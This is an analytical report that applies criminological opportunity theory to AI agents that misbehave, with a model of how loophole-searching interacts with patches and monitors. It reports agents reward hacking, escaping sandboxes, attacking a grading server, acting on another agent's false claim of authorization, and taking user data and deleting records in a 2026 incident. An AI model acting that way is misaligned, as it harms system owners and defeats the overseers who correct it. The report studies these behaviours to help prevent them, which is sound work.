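# Opportunistic and opportunity-seeking misbehavior in AI agents

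## What separates taking an opportunity from seeking one

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as files, code and a network. Agents sometimes reach the goal in ways that break the rules or go against what the person who set the task evidently expected. An opportunity, or loophole, is anything in the agent's setting that makes this possible, such as an answer key in the wrong folder, a test that accepts wrong answers, or a password that nobody changed.

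An agent misbehaves opportunistically when it uses a loophole it comes across while working, and is opportunity-seeking when it spends effort to find or create a loophole and keeps trying after someone closes one. The difference began to matter in practice in 2026, when AI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

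Two invented runs show the contrast. In both, a user asks an agent for a program that predicts house prices, and a grading script compares the predictions with the true prices. In the first run, the agent lists its working folder, sees a file of true prices that somebody forgot to delete, and copies them into its submission. In the second run, the folder holds no such file. The agent builds four honest models, and the grader rejects all four. It then scans the network, finds the grading server, tries several ways to log in, writes a program that exploits a bug in the server, and copies the true prices from there. The two submissions are identical and get full marks.

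Both runs are cases of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was supposed to measure. The agent that attacked the server also left its sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine-learning research, sorts such cases by whether the reward captured the designer's goal badly or the environment failed to keep the agent within its intended limits. This classification is useful for fixing the flaw, but it doesn't cover how the agent found it.

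### The counterfactual test

The two runs differ in whether the agent would have worked honestly, stopped, or looked for another loophole if the one it used had not been there. The agent that copied a file from its own folder would probably have built a model of house prices instead. The agent that broke into the server had no easy loophole, so it went looking for one. If someone had patched the bug it found, it would most likely have looked for another.

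Criminologists have argued over the human version of this question since the 1970s. As Ronald Clarke (2012) set out in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really? And so what?*, removing opportunities should reduce crime if opportunity is a cause of it, but should only move crime elsewhere if opportunity merely determines when and where it happens.

To find out whether an agent would have looked for a loophole if it hadn't come across one, evaluators have to remove the loophole and rerun the task many times, because the same agent can behave differently each time. The reruns show how often it goes looking. For example, of 100 reruns without the forgotten file, perhaps 80 end in honest work, 15 in a report that the task is too hard, and 5 in a search for another way to get the answers. The timing of the removal also matters, because an agent that never encountered a loophole may behave differently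 from one that used a loophole successfully and then found it closed.

Counting breaches is not enough either, since an agent can search hard and find nothing. Three other quantities are more useful. Exposure is the share of runs in which the agent becomes aware of an opportunity. The acceptance rate is the share of known opportunities that it uses. Search effort is the number of steps, tries or resources it spends looking. Suppose a forgotten answer file sits in the folder in 100 runs, and the agent notices it in 40 and uses it in 30. Exposure is then 40 percent and the acceptance rate 75 percent. Neither rate measures search effort, so in the other 60 runs the agent could have been working on the house prices or looking for opportunities in the wrong places.

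Impossible tasks, which an agent cannot complete by permitted means, whether by design or by mistake, make the test sharper because they rule out honest success. The agent can only stop, report the conflict or cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) built 20 small coding tasks of this kind. One asks for a function that recognizes palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but one of its five tests requires the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama", so no correct solution passes every test. However, an agent may reasonably think such a task is broken and try to repair it. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cheating across ten kinds of work, avoided obviously impossible tasks for that reason.

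The reasoning trace, the text a model writes before or between its actions, can help identify search, but it doesn't replace the reruns. If an agent writes that it needs another way in, that is decent evidence of search, but the absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence of innocence. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), a review by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of its own cybersecurity tests, found that models often cheated without any reasoning about it in the trace.

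### What the distinction leaves open

Either kind of misbehavior can be serious or minor. An agent can do great harm with an opportunity it finds by chance. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. A configuration mistake had left an internet connection open, so the model did not have to break anything to reach it. An agent may also search at length for something minor, such as a way around a formatting check.

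Whether an agent sought an opportunity or came across it doesn't settle whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in those runs. Reward hacking in general requires neither deception nor an intent to evade evaluation, according to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), an analysis of risks in software engineering by AI agents. AISI likewise uses the word "cheating" without implying deceptive intent. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, possibly from real misunderstanding. An agent can search openly and report everything it did, while one that stumbled on an answer file can hide having found it.

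Knowingly exploiting a loophole is different from seeking one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of games with built-in loopholes, argues that models hacked the games deliberately, because their reasoning traces acknowledged the rules before the models broke them. This is good evidence that the hacks were not accidental, but it does not show that the models would have looked for loopholes if none had been built in.

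The labels also describe how a model behaves in a particular setting, not necessarily a fixed trait. Phan and colleagues ran the same models under two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate was 41.6 percent under its maker's harness and 96.6 percent under a general one. A model's statements about itself are a poor guide to any underlying trait. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in Ozer and Nti's workplace dilemmas, but it cheated in 86 percent of runs on their impossible coding tasks. Clarke cites experiments from the 1920s that found a similar effect of setting in people. Whether schoolchildren cheated depended mostly on the situation, including the risk of being caught. So "an opportunity-seeking agent" means an agent that searches for opportunities under certain conditions, and anyone who uses the phrase should state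 those conditions.

### Exploration and the cases in between

Taking an opportunity is hard to distinguish from seeking one, largely because users want agents to look around. Agents have to list folders, read error logs and open tests to be useful. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tests agents with access to files and code, treats finding a weak parser or a stray metadata file as part of normal exploration. Some tasks even require the skills needed for a break-in. AISI's cybersecurity tests, for example, require a model to hack, but only within a defined scope.

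Users value persistence too. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimization process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. Their best-known example of a breakthrough is from 2016, when the Go program AlphaGo played a move so unconventional that onlookers suspected an operator's error, and went on to win the game. A developer who trained away all unexpected search would also lose breakthroughs like this one.

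Whether something is a loophole depends on the assignment. Consulting a published proof is ordinary research when a user wants a theorem settled, but cheating when an interviewer wants to see what the agent can do alone. Phan and colleagues therefore plant honeypots, which are loopholes placed in a test to see whether an agent finds and uses them, and in most categories they count only using a loophole as cheating. For example, an agent that notices that a photograph's metadata points to a file of coordinates has not cheated unless it reads the file. This rule is fair to the agent and suits a test of whether it takes opportunities, but it mostly leaves out whether the agent looks for them. A low score shows only that the agent did not use the loopholes it was offered.

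A step that would make no sense to someone trying to do the job honestly is a rough sign that an agent is seeking an opportunity to misbehave. An honest worker might read the error log but would not guess passwords on the grading server. Reading the grader's source code to learn why it rejects a correct answer could be honest work or a search for a way to cheat, and much of what agents do is similarly ambiguous.

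Some real cases have features of both. In one of Phan and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein that binds to a target, as a test of its abilities for a manager. A leftover log gave the location of a colleague's accepted designs. The agent read the log but did its own work, and the checker rejected seven designs. The agent then searched the file system for the colleague's files, wrote that it should not look at them, and opened one in its next action. It came across the location through ordinary reading, which is opportunistic, but it later searched for the files, which is opportunity-seeking. The search was short and aimed at something the agent already knew existed, so the case is probably nearer the opportunistic end. Reruns without the log would show whether the seven rejections alone were enough to make it search.

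Repeated failure may be a trigger in its own right. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked inside three models for a pattern of activity that tracks how badly a task is going. They derived the pattern from everyday stories that contained no hacking, and found that on impossible or difficult coding tasks it rose over the turns before a hack. In Qwen3.6-27B, damping the pattern moderately reduced cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, though, the pattern was just as present in runs that failed honestly, so in that model it indicates that a task is going badly but doesn't predict how the agent will respond. An agent that cheats in response to repeated failure would be honest on easy tasks and opportunity-seeking on hard ones.

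Taking one opportunity can also lead an agent to seek others. Roth and colleagues report that a model which hacks once almost always hacks again within the same run. Clarke similarly claims that regularly encountering opportunities can lead people already disposed to crime to seek more, though he says the evidence for this needs strengthening. If the same is true of agents, leaving a loophole open does damage beyond its own use, because the agent learns that looking for loopholes is worthwhile. *Crimes of Crisis and Opportunity* (Weisburd and Waring, 2001) makes a related comparison between white-collar criminals who offend once or twice and those who offend chronically.

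### Why prevention depends on it

Closing known loopholes should stop an agent that only exploits those it comes across, but an agent that searches for them may just find another. Criminology has a developed vocabulary for this, and Ozer and Nti apply some of it to AI. They say they are borrowing it as a framework for measurement, not claiming that machines are offenders.

Opportunity reduction means preventing offences by making them harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable, without changing the offender. For an agent, this could mean deleting the answer file, logging every command, giving no credit for copied answers, or stating in the prompt what the agent may not use. Part of the offender's risk comes from guardians, who are people or systems able to notice an offence and stop it. Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, stress that guardians are usually ordinary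 people, such as neighbors or co-workers whose presence discourages theft, rather than police officers. The nearest equivalents for an agent are a human reviewer and a monitoring program that can halt a run.

Displacement occurs when a blocked offender switches to another place, time, target, method or offence. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* uses the word only for changes that offenders make so that they can continue offending. If one model gives up and a different model later finds a new loophole, that is replacement, which calls for a different remedy. The guide calls displacement benign when the new offence does less harm than the old one, and malign when it does more. An agent that loses access to a forgotten file and attacks a server instead would be an example of malign displacement. The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which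 offending also falls beyond the places or targets that a measure covered. For example, an agent that meets a rule against using one answer file might leave other answer files alone too.

Displacement is far from automatic among people. Felson and Clarke give the example of a supermarket that tightens its security. Casual shoplifters will not move to another shop unless it is equally convenient, they are even less likely to steal from the office instead, and hardly any will start snatching groceries from pensioners. Felson and Clarke argue that offenders displace when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The analogy with agents is weak here because agents can retry more easily. A second attempt takes a shoplifter time, nerve and money, while an agent uses computing time that somebody else has bought. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* also points out that agents iterate orders of magnitude faster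 than humans. When retrying is this easy, even a slight tendency to search for another route could defeat a patch. In the Hugging Face case, agents found a new way onto the internet after OpenAI had rebuilt the service they first exploited.

A developer who assumes an agent is careless when it is actually searching for ways to misbehave will keep fixing individual vulnerabilities indefinitely. If the developer instead takes every lapse as a sign of searching, they will add isolation and monitoring where deleting a file would have been enough.

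The evidence that could distinguish taking an opportunity from seeking one is scattered across several sources. Criminologists have interviewed burglars about how they choose targets and have measured what happened to crime after someone removed an opportunity, which tests the counterfactual most directly, though only in people. Experiments with planted loopholes are good at measuring how often an agent takes an opportunity but poor at measuring how hard it searches for one. Experiments that vary instructions, pressure or oversight show how much the setting affects behavior, and training records can show a habit of searching as it forms. Logs and reasoning traces come closest to showing the search itself. The incidents of 2026 have the highest stakes but no control group.

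## Theories of opportunity and a simple model of search

Most theories of crime focus on why some people become offenders. Others assume that willing offenders exist and focus on why a crime happens at a particular place and time. These theories don't depend on an offender's character, so they are easier to apply to AI agents. Simple arithmetic based on them shows why closing loopholes can stop one agent but barely affect another.

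### How opportunity theories explain a crime

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson introduced routine activity theory in a 1979 article on American crime trends. According to the theory, a predatory crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target in the absence of a capable guardian. In *The Where, When and How of Crime*, Townsley imagines a student who leaves a laptop unattended in a quiet park while buying a drink. If a thief comes by and nobody is watching, all three conditions hold, but if any one of them were missing, the theft wouldn't happen.

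This simple theory explains how crime can rise without people becoming more criminal. After the Second World War, Western households acquired more valuable goods that were easy to carry, and more women took paid jobs, so fewer people were at home to guard them. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms*, which gives this account, adds that each condition is a matter of degree. Even a dummy camera can act as a guardian if thieves believe it works.

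Later versions of the theory added other people who can prevent a crime. A handler influences the offender, such as a mother whose opinion matters to a teenager, and a place manager controls the setting, such as a car park attendant. Some criminologists also count the offender's resources as a separate condition, since a burglar who needs a ladder can't do much if all the ladders nearby are locked away.

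The rational choice perspective, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke set out in the mid-1980s, deals with the offender's decisions. It assumes that offenders have some purpose, pay some attention to effort, risk and reward, and could have acted otherwise. They needn't consider every option, and they may want excitement rather than money. The College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022) goes much further and describes offenders as maximizing reward while minimizing risk. Because people differ in how much they want the reward, a small increase in effort deters only those who were close to not bothering.

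Cornish and Clarke distinguish involvement decisions, about whether someone is ready to commit a certain kind of crime, from event decisions, about where, when and how to commit it. Someone may decide to steal cars long before choosing one. Cornish later broke the event into a sequence of steps, which he called a "crime script". In his example, a joyrider collects tools, enters a car park, loiters without attracting attention, picks a car, breaks in and drives out. Each step can fail. The car park may be closed, the driver may come back, or someone may have locked the gates for the night.

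Situational crime prevention puts these ideas to work against specific crimes. Clothes shops, for example, sometimes lose whole armfuls of expensive garments at once. If the staff hang them with the hooks facing in alternate directions, a thief can't quickly sweep up a rack, and nobody has had to identify the thief or reform anyone. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, sort 25 such techniques under five aims:

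- increasing the effort, for example with steering locks
- increasing the risks, for example with street lighting or security guards
- reducing the rewards, for example with ink tags that ruin a stolen garment
- reducing provocations, for example with efficient queues and polite service
- removing excuses, for example with roadside displays that show drivers their speed

In 1997 Clarke reworded the older aims so that they referred to *perceived* effort and risk. The change matters for agents too, because a missing network connection blocks any agent, but a warning affects only an agent that reads it and gives it some weight.

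### Whether situations can create the motive

"Reducing provocations" joined the list in response to Richard Wortley, who argued in a series of papers from 1996 onwards that researchers had concentrated on opportunities and neglected the ways a situation can make someone want to offend. He called these influences precipitators and described four kinds. Prompts bring the act to mind, as an open window might suggest a burglary. Pressures come from other people, such as a boss who tells an employee to falsify the accounts. Permissions weaken moral objections, for example when everyone else seems to be taking bribes. Provocations, such as frustration, crowding or noise, cause stress and anger. In Wortley's two-stage model, precipitators first create the urge to offend, and the person then weighs the advantages and disadvantages of acting on it.

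Wortley also warned that reducing opportunities can backfire. Visible measures such as bolts, screens and dictatorial notices may provoke people or challenge a committed offender to try harder.

Cornish and Clarke accept many of Wortley's techniques but doubt that precipitators matter as much as opportunities. They think people bring long-standing needs to every situation, so an insult starts a fight mainly among those whose reputation depends on answering it. One opportunity may be enough for someone who is already willing to offend, but making an unwilling person willing can take many irritations. They expect provocations to be strongest in places that people can't leave, such as prisons. They also admit that nobody can yet say how many offenders situations have pushed into crime, and that the same facts often support both accounts. For example, a rowdy bar may have many fights because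 it provokes them or because it attracts people who like fighting.

The same ambiguity arises with an agent that cheats after failing repeatedly at an impossible task. The failures may have created the tendency to cheat, or they may have revealed one that training had already produced. If the failures created it, the developer should fix the tasks or let the agent stop, but if it came from training, better tasks would only hide it.

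*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares criminological theories with recent AI incidents and finds that Wortley's precipitators fit those incidents more closely than the 25 techniques do. It classes tasks with no permitted solution as provocations. In the Hugging Face case, a hesitating agent went ahead after another agent announced that authorization had arrived, and the article counts that announcement as a pressure. Some prompts told models that they had no internet access, which the article counts as a permission because the models' reasoning treated it as a license to attack whatever they could reach.

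### Kinds of offender

Cornish and Clarke's reply to Wortley divides offenders into simplified ideal types. One type, the predatory offender, has few scruples, has already decided to commit a certain kind of crime, and enters situations for the opportunities they offer. Such offenders may notice opportunities, look for them or create them, depending on their skill and experience. Appeals to conscience don't work on them, so prevention has to make the crime harder, riskier or less rewarding.

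Mundane offenders are mostly law-abiding people who speed, pilfer at work or fiddle their expenses. They have a conscience and need an excuse, so a clear rule or a well-placed reminder may stop them even at the last moment. Cornish and Clarke think that mundane offenders rarely search consciously for opportunities, although some may quietly choose situations that provide an excuse. The provoked offender, a type they derive from Wortley's work, isn't ready to offend until pressured or provoked.

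Cornish and Clarke recommend assuming a predatory offender by default, partly because people who plan for a committed offender are less likely to underestimate the task. They compare situational prevention to a computer program in which the other offender types are optional settings.

*White-Collar Crime and Criminal Careers*, the book that contains Weisburd and Waring's chapter on crisis and opportunity, presents a different typology. It draws on presentence investigation reports, which American probation officers write to inform the judge about the offence and the offender's background. The material comes from a study of about 1,000 white-collar offenders that Weisburd, Waring and colleagues (1993) published under the same title. The types include crisis responders, who broke the law to deal with an emergency in their business or private life; opportunity takers, who used an unusual chance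 that came their way; and opportunity seekers, who looked for chances or created them.

These labels match the subject of this report almost word for word, but the evidence behind them has limits. A convicted embezzler has good reason to tell a probation officer about a crisis, and the officer writes the report after the fact. The types come from careful readings of life histories, and no one could test what each offender would have done without the opportunity.

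The two typologies only partly overlap. Opportunity seekers resemble predatory offenders, and crisis responders resemble provoked ones, although their crisis may come from their wider lives and not from the scene of the crime. The mundane offender is harder to equate with the opportunity taker, because the first is defined by conscience and the second by having used a chance that turned up. A model needs to treat willingness to use a loophole and willingness to look for one as separate quantities, since a person with no scruples may be too lazy to search and a scrupulous person may search hard when desperate.

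Cornish and Clarke also object to calling one type of offender "opportunistic", because in their view all offenders use opportunities. A crime that looks spontaneous may rest on an earlier decision that the observer never saw. A practiced burglar who notices an open window on the way to the shops will take the opportunity, but he would have gone out searching the next day if he hadn't seen it. Likewise, an agent that copies an answer file it found by accident might have searched for one if it hadn't found it.

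### An illustrative model of search

A small model makes the difference between taking and seeking easier to see. All its numbers are invented. The chance P that a run ends in misbehavior is

P = e·a + (1 − e)·s·[1 − (1 − q)^n]·a

Here e is the chance that the agent meets a ready loophole, a is the acceptance rate, s is the chance that the agent searches if it meets none, q is the chance that a single try finds something, and n is the number of tries. The first part, e·a, covers agents that meet a loophole and use it, and the second part covers the rest. One try fails with probability 1 − q, so all n tries fail with probability (1 − q)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n.

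Suppose an agent comes across a loophole without searching in 20 percent of runs and uses 80 percent of the loopholes it knows about. If it never searches, it misbehaves in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent of runs. Now suppose it searches whenever it doesn't come across one, and each of its 200 tries has a 2 percent chance of success. The search almost always succeeds, so the agent knows of a loophole in nearly 99 percent of runs and misbehaves in about 79 percent.

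A developer then makes every kind of loophole ten times rarer, which cuts e to 0.02 and q to 0.002. The non-searcher's rate falls tenfold, to 1.6 percent, but the searcher's rate with 200 tries falls only to about 27 percent. With 1,000 tries, the searcher's rate falls from about 80 percent to about 69 percent. The searcher's success depends on q multiplied by n, which is the number of finds to expect if it makes every try. With 1,000 tries, the developer's work reduces that number from 20 to 2, which is still more than the one find the agent needs.

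The table compares this with other measures. The monitor in the last two rows has a 2 percent chance of ending the run after each failed try.

| Measure | Non-searcher | Searcher, 200 tries | Searcher, 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 79% | 80% |
| Ready loopholes ten times rarer | 1.6% | 79% | 80% |
| All loopholes ten times rarer | 1.6% | 27% | 69% |
| Acceptance rate halved | 8% | 39% | 40% |
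| Monitor | 16% | 48% | 48% |
| All loopholes ten times rarer, with monitor | 1.6% | 9% | 9% |

Deleting a forgotten answer file lowers e, but removing only ready loopholes has almost no effect on the searcher, which finds another one. Fixing bugs in the grading server or isolating the network lowers q, and limiting steps or computing time lowers n. All of these measures increase effort in the sense of situational prevention. Refusing credit for copied answers reduces the reward and so lowers a, and perhaps also s, if the agent takes it into account. Clear rules remove excuses and should lower a in an agent that behaves like a mundane offender. Letting an agent report a broken task and stop without penalty removes a provocation, which should lower s.

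The formula has no term for the monitor, but the monitor changes the result more than one might expect. Each additional try would otherwise improve the agent's chances, but the monitor may end the run after any failed try. Once loopholes are rare, the monitor is about ten times as likely to end the run on a given try as the agent is to find a loophole, so the search succeeds about one time in eleven, and allowing 1,000 tries instead of 200 makes hardly any difference. In this model, detection and loophole removal work much better together than either does alone.

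Wortley's warning about backfiring fits the model too. Suppose the tenfold cut obstructs the non-searcher so much that it starts searching in half of the runs where it meets no opportunity, with 200 tries each time. Its rate is then about 15 percent, nearly what it was before the cut.

The formula also shows why honeypots are a poor measure of search. If every agent sees the planted loophole, e is 1 and the formula reduces to P = a, so the searcher and the non-searcher both misbehave in 80 percent of runs.

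Several assumptions do a lot of work here:

- Tries are independent and equally promising. In practice an agent may learn from its failures, which raises q, or use up the easy ideas first, which lowers it. If no loophole exists at all, q is zero and persistence gains nothing.
- The acceptance rate is the same for loopholes met by chance and loopholes found by searching. An agent that has spent hours looking for a way in would probably use it more often.
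- An agent that declines a ready loophole doesn't go on to search for another.
- Runs are separate. Agents that share what they find pool their tries, so n could be far larger than any one agent's budget suggests.
- All misbehavior counts the same. A searcher that ends up attacking a server may do more harm in a few runs than a non-searcher does in many.

For these reasons, the percentages can't be used to predict how real agents will behave. The general pattern is more likely to hold. Removing a share of the loopholes reduces exploitation by the same share if an agent doesn't search, but by much less if it can easily make many attempts.

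### Applying criminology to machines

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, called on criminologists to stop treating AI only as a tool for research or for human offenders, and to study AI agents as actors that interact with one another. Campedelli distinguishes deviant behavior, which departs from technical or social expectations, from unlawful behavior, which breaks codified rules, and criminal behavior, which falls under criminal law. An agent that games a grading script is usually deviant but not unlawful or criminal. The distinction lets researchers study such behavior early, without first deciding whether a machine can commit a crime.

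Campedelli doubts, however, that theories about people will apply unchanged to machines. The article focuses on two theories in which people learn crime from those around them. Campedelli argues that machine learning is a statistical process without consciousness, that machines may imitate each other much faster than people do, and that they may have no guilt or empathy to restrain them. Campedelli also expects models to drift from human behavior patterns as developers train them on more text written by other models.

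Lemieux and Abouzeid took up the call in 2026, when there was much more to study. They compared 11 families of theories with 18 documented incidents and found that routine activity theory was among the best fits. The theory deliberately leaves motive aside, which is why Felson preferred the term "likely offender" to "motivated offender". An investigator can therefore ask who was supposed to control the agent, the target and the setting without first deciding what, if anything, the agent wanted. In the Hugging Face case, Lemieux and Abouzeid found that all three controls had failed. No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, a package server gave them a way onto the internet, and Hugging Face's security software detected the attack but didn't alert the staff on call.

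Because routine activity theory leaves out motive, it is less useful for deciding whether an agent was searching. Under the theory, an agent that copies a forgotten file and one that breaks into a server are both likely offenders. The theory helps developers find what to fix, but it can't be used to estimate s.

Theories that rest on emotion or social ties transfer less well. General strain theory explains crime through negative feelings, which Lemieux and Abouzeid say nobody can attribute to the agents. The activity pattern that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found might have a similar effect without any feeling, but in one of their models it didn't distinguish hacking from honest failure. Of the social bonds that are supposed to keep people law-abiding, such as attachment to family, only belief in the rules has any counterpart in an agent. Self-control theory also fits poorly, because it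 describes impulsive offenders who think only of the short term, whereas the models in Anthropic's incidents kept going for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Few impulsive offenders would try a thousand times, so experience with them may be a poor guide to how well removing loopholes works against a persistent agent.

Rational choice theory applies only partly to AI agents. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an OpenAI model that was looking for earnings data, compared several routes, and changed tactics as each one failed, much as Cornish and Clarke would expect. But the bad consequences fell on its developer and the owners of the systems it accessed, not on the agent. A thief who risks prison has a reason to stop that an agent may lack. The threat of detection should therefore deter an agent only if training or instructions have made detection matter to it, though a monitor that halts the run works either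 way.

Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that a good fit between a theory and an incident doesn't show that the theory explains it. They could include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and they had no matching cases in which agents behaved well. Technical explanations such as reward hacking, a misconfigured test environment or unclear authorization often explain the same incidents equally well. For now, criminology is most clearly useful for identifying where someone could have intervened, including places outside the developer's control. To test whether blocked goals push agents toward forbidden means, they propose comparing solvable and unsolvable tasks under identical safeguards.

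## How human offenders search: interviews, simulations and location records

Much of what criminologists know about how offenders find targets comes from studies of burglars. Researchers have tried to learn whether a burglar happened to pass the house he chose, went out looking for one like it, or picked it days before. Published estimates of the share of burglars who are opportunists range from 7 percent to over 75 percent, mostly because researchers defined "opportunist" differently.

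### What burglars told interviewers

Maguire (1980), in *Burglary as Opportunity*, studied 40 persistent burglars, most of whom set out intending to burgle and rarely failed to find a chance. Maguire expected burglars who were kept out of houses to turn to other kinds of theft, since most of the 40 had earlier convictions for offences such as shoplifting, car theft or check fraud. Those convictions show that the burglars committed several kinds of crime, but they don't show that blocking one kind would have led to another.

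Maguire and Bennett's 1982 book combined police records from the Thames Valley with interviews of victims and known burglars, according to Winchester and Jackson (1982). Its types of burglar included high-level professionals, who planned a good deal, and low-level amateurs, according to Addis (2017), a thesis on burglary in Leeds. These types rank burglars by skill and give little information about how they came across a house.

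A three-way division that does address this became common in the 1980s. *Searchers and Opportunists* (Maguire, 1988) describes planners, who choose and study a target well beforehand; searchers, who go out to find a suitable house and burgle it; and opportunists, who react to a chance that turns up. Planners haven't necessarily searched, since they may have first noticed the house by accident.

Bennett and Wright (1984) used these categories in interviews with convicted burglars in southern England, all men in prison or on probation. They counted only 7 percent of a sample of 117 as opportunists, and were surprised to find so few. Their strict definition required an opportunist to commit the burglary on the spot.

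They also asked the burglars what they would do if something prevented the burglary, which is close to the counterfactual test. Over half said they would give up and go home, and many others said they sometimes would. But many also said they would try again within a few days or weeks. Such a man looks like an opportunist over a single evening but like a seeker over a month. Evaluators who end an agent's run soon after it meets an obstacle could likewise mistake a seeker for an opportunist.

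For *Decision-making by house burglars* (2004), Hearnden and Magill interviewed 82 men in southern England. Of the 73 who were asked about their latest burglary, 14 called it completely pre-planned and 20 called it a spur-of-the-moment decision. Most of the rest had decided to burgle well in advance but chose the house and the method later. Nee and Meenaghan's 2006 interviews with 50 experienced burglars in two British prisons showed a similar pattern. Addis reports that a small group were planners, who usually knew about the target for some days, while some drug users decided to offend only at the scene. Most of the 50 fell between these two groups and searched for a target step by step.

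### Burglars revisit their old targets

The most serious challenge to these findings came from *Residential Burglary*, a Texas study by Cromwell, Olson and Avary, who suspected that burglars describe their crimes as more orderly than they were. They recruited 30 active burglars and spent 310 hours with them. After an ordinary interview, each burglar took a researcher to houses he or she had burgled, by the original route where possible, and explained what had made each house attractive.

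In the interviews, the burglars could describe a textbook burglary, with careful observation and a planned escape. At the houses, they said they had often decided to break in because they saw an open garage door or a family leaving for school. Cromwell and colleagues call making past burglaries sound more planned than they were "retrospective rationalism", and compare it to a police officer who describes an interrogation by reciting the manual. They think pride also played a part, because burglars admire professionalism and few would at first admit to opportunism. About half of the burglars also denied regular drug use at first, but all of them turned out to be users.

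Burglars exploited an opportunity in over 75 percent of the reconstructed burglaries. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bennett and Wright's 7 percent, because Cromwell and colleagues counted searchers as opportunists. Their figure combines burglars who happened to pass a vulnerable house, burglars who had visited the house earlier for a legitimate reason, and burglars who drove around looking for a vulnerable house, without giving separate shares. They classed 21 of the 30 burglars as "journeymen", experienced burglars who prefer to search out or create opportunities. The site visits are therefore good reason to doubt that burglars plan as much as they say, but not to doubt that they search.

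The same person could also both search for targets and act on chance opportunities. One burglar, Ramon, saw a large house while cruising for targets, decided it was too big to tackle alone, and returned about a week later with three others. Another time, he was walking home from a party when he passed an empty house with an open window, and he burgled it at once. Debbie, who was addicted to heroin, searched less when her need was urgent. She said that if she had saved no heroin from the night before, she stole whatever she could find to pay for her first dose of the day. After that dose, she planned her burglaries with some care.

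The Texas study also has weaknesses. A burglar standing in front of a house may give too much weight to what is visible there, such as a window, and too little to the decision to go out that morning. Cromwell and colleagues stress that their burglars, unlike those in earlier research, were not in custody, but criminal justice agencies referred the first three, who then helped recruit the others.

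All these samples probably miss many pure opportunists. Cromwell and colleagues accepted only people who admitted at least two burglaries a month. Of Hearnden and Magill's 82 interviewees, 62 were in custody, and on average they had first burgled a house 12 years earlier. A teenager who once climbed through an open window and never did it again would probably not appear in either group. The samples may also miss the best planners, if they are rarely caught. According to Meenaghan's *The Development of Dysfunctional Expertise in Burglars* (2020), police clear up around 17 percent of burglaries in England and Wales, so nobody knows how most burglars choose their targets.

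### Noticing without searching

Some burglars notice possible targets while going about their lives, much as a carpenter notices the workmanship of a house. Cromwell and colleagues call this "alert opportunism", which is neither planned search nor simple luck. One burglar in their study, Jesse, used to cycle to a skating rink when he was younger. If he liked the look of a house on the way there, he burgled it on the way home. Another, Ramon, watched one house on his way to work for a couple of weeks.

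Similarly, 57 robbers who were not in custody in a large Midwestern city said in interviews that they had found valuable targets while busy with something else. Chance finds like these affected whom they robbed, but the finds depended partly on the robbers, who had to recognize the opportunity and be ready to act on it.

Crime pattern theory holds that offenders find most of their targets in places they already know, such as the areas around home, work and friends' houses and the routes between them. Townsley illustrates the role of routine with an imagined burglar who buys coffee at the same café every morning and gradually learns that an elderly neighbor leaves home at seven to walk his dog. The burglar would have gone for coffee anyway, so watching takes almost no extra effort.

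People like this are hard to classify as either opportunistic or opportunity-seeking, because two criteria that usually agree conflict here. They aren't seeking if that means making an effort, but they are if it means going on to another target when one is closed, since they will soon pass another open window.

In the search model, alertness raises the chance of coming across an opportunity without searching. Prevention should therefore work on Jesse roughly as it does on an opportunist, unless he started making special trips, although he would start from a higher rate. An agent that looks for shortcuts in every file it opens for its task would be in a similar position. It takes no extra steps, but it notices more loopholes than an agent that reads only for the task.

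### Watching burglars at work

Burglars tidy up their stories, so some researchers have tried to watch them instead. *Psychologists study burglars' expertise* (Jarrett, 2015) describes how Claire Nee's team filmed six former burglars, who had each committed hundreds of burglaries, as they entered and robbed a house prepared for the study. Such a small group can show what skilled burglars can do, but not how common the skill is.

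In a larger study (*Learning on the job*), Nee, van Gelder and colleagues had 56 imprisoned burglars, 50 other offenders and 55 people with no criminal record carry out a mock burglary in a virtual-reality neighborhood. The burglars covered less distance at the scene and took different goods than the other two groups did. The comparison with other offenders suggests that these differences came from experience of burglary and not just from a willingness to break the law.

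Meenaghan similarly had imprisoned burglars talk through their decisions while moving around a virtual neighborhood. In a first trial with 61 burglars, the simulation helped them remember more and speak more openly. Meenaghan then compared 37 burglars aged 18 to 21 with 33 older ones. Both groups showed signs of expertise, but the older men were better at searching the house and picking out the most valuable goods.

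Much of this skill seems to be automatic. In the 2006 interviews, 45 of the 50 burglars described searching in a predictable pattern, and 37 used words suggesting they did it without thinking. In a related article, Meenaghan (2020) found that excitement drew people into burglary but habit later took over, and that their decisions seemed automatic from first thinking of a burglary to committing it.

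Interviews may understate search when it is automatic, which is the opposite problem to retrospective rationalism. A practiced burglar may sincerely say that he "just saw" a house after scanning forty others without realizing it. Interviews may also exaggerate planning, because a proud burglar may claim to have planned a crime that he stumbled into. Researchers cannot simply subtract one error from the other.

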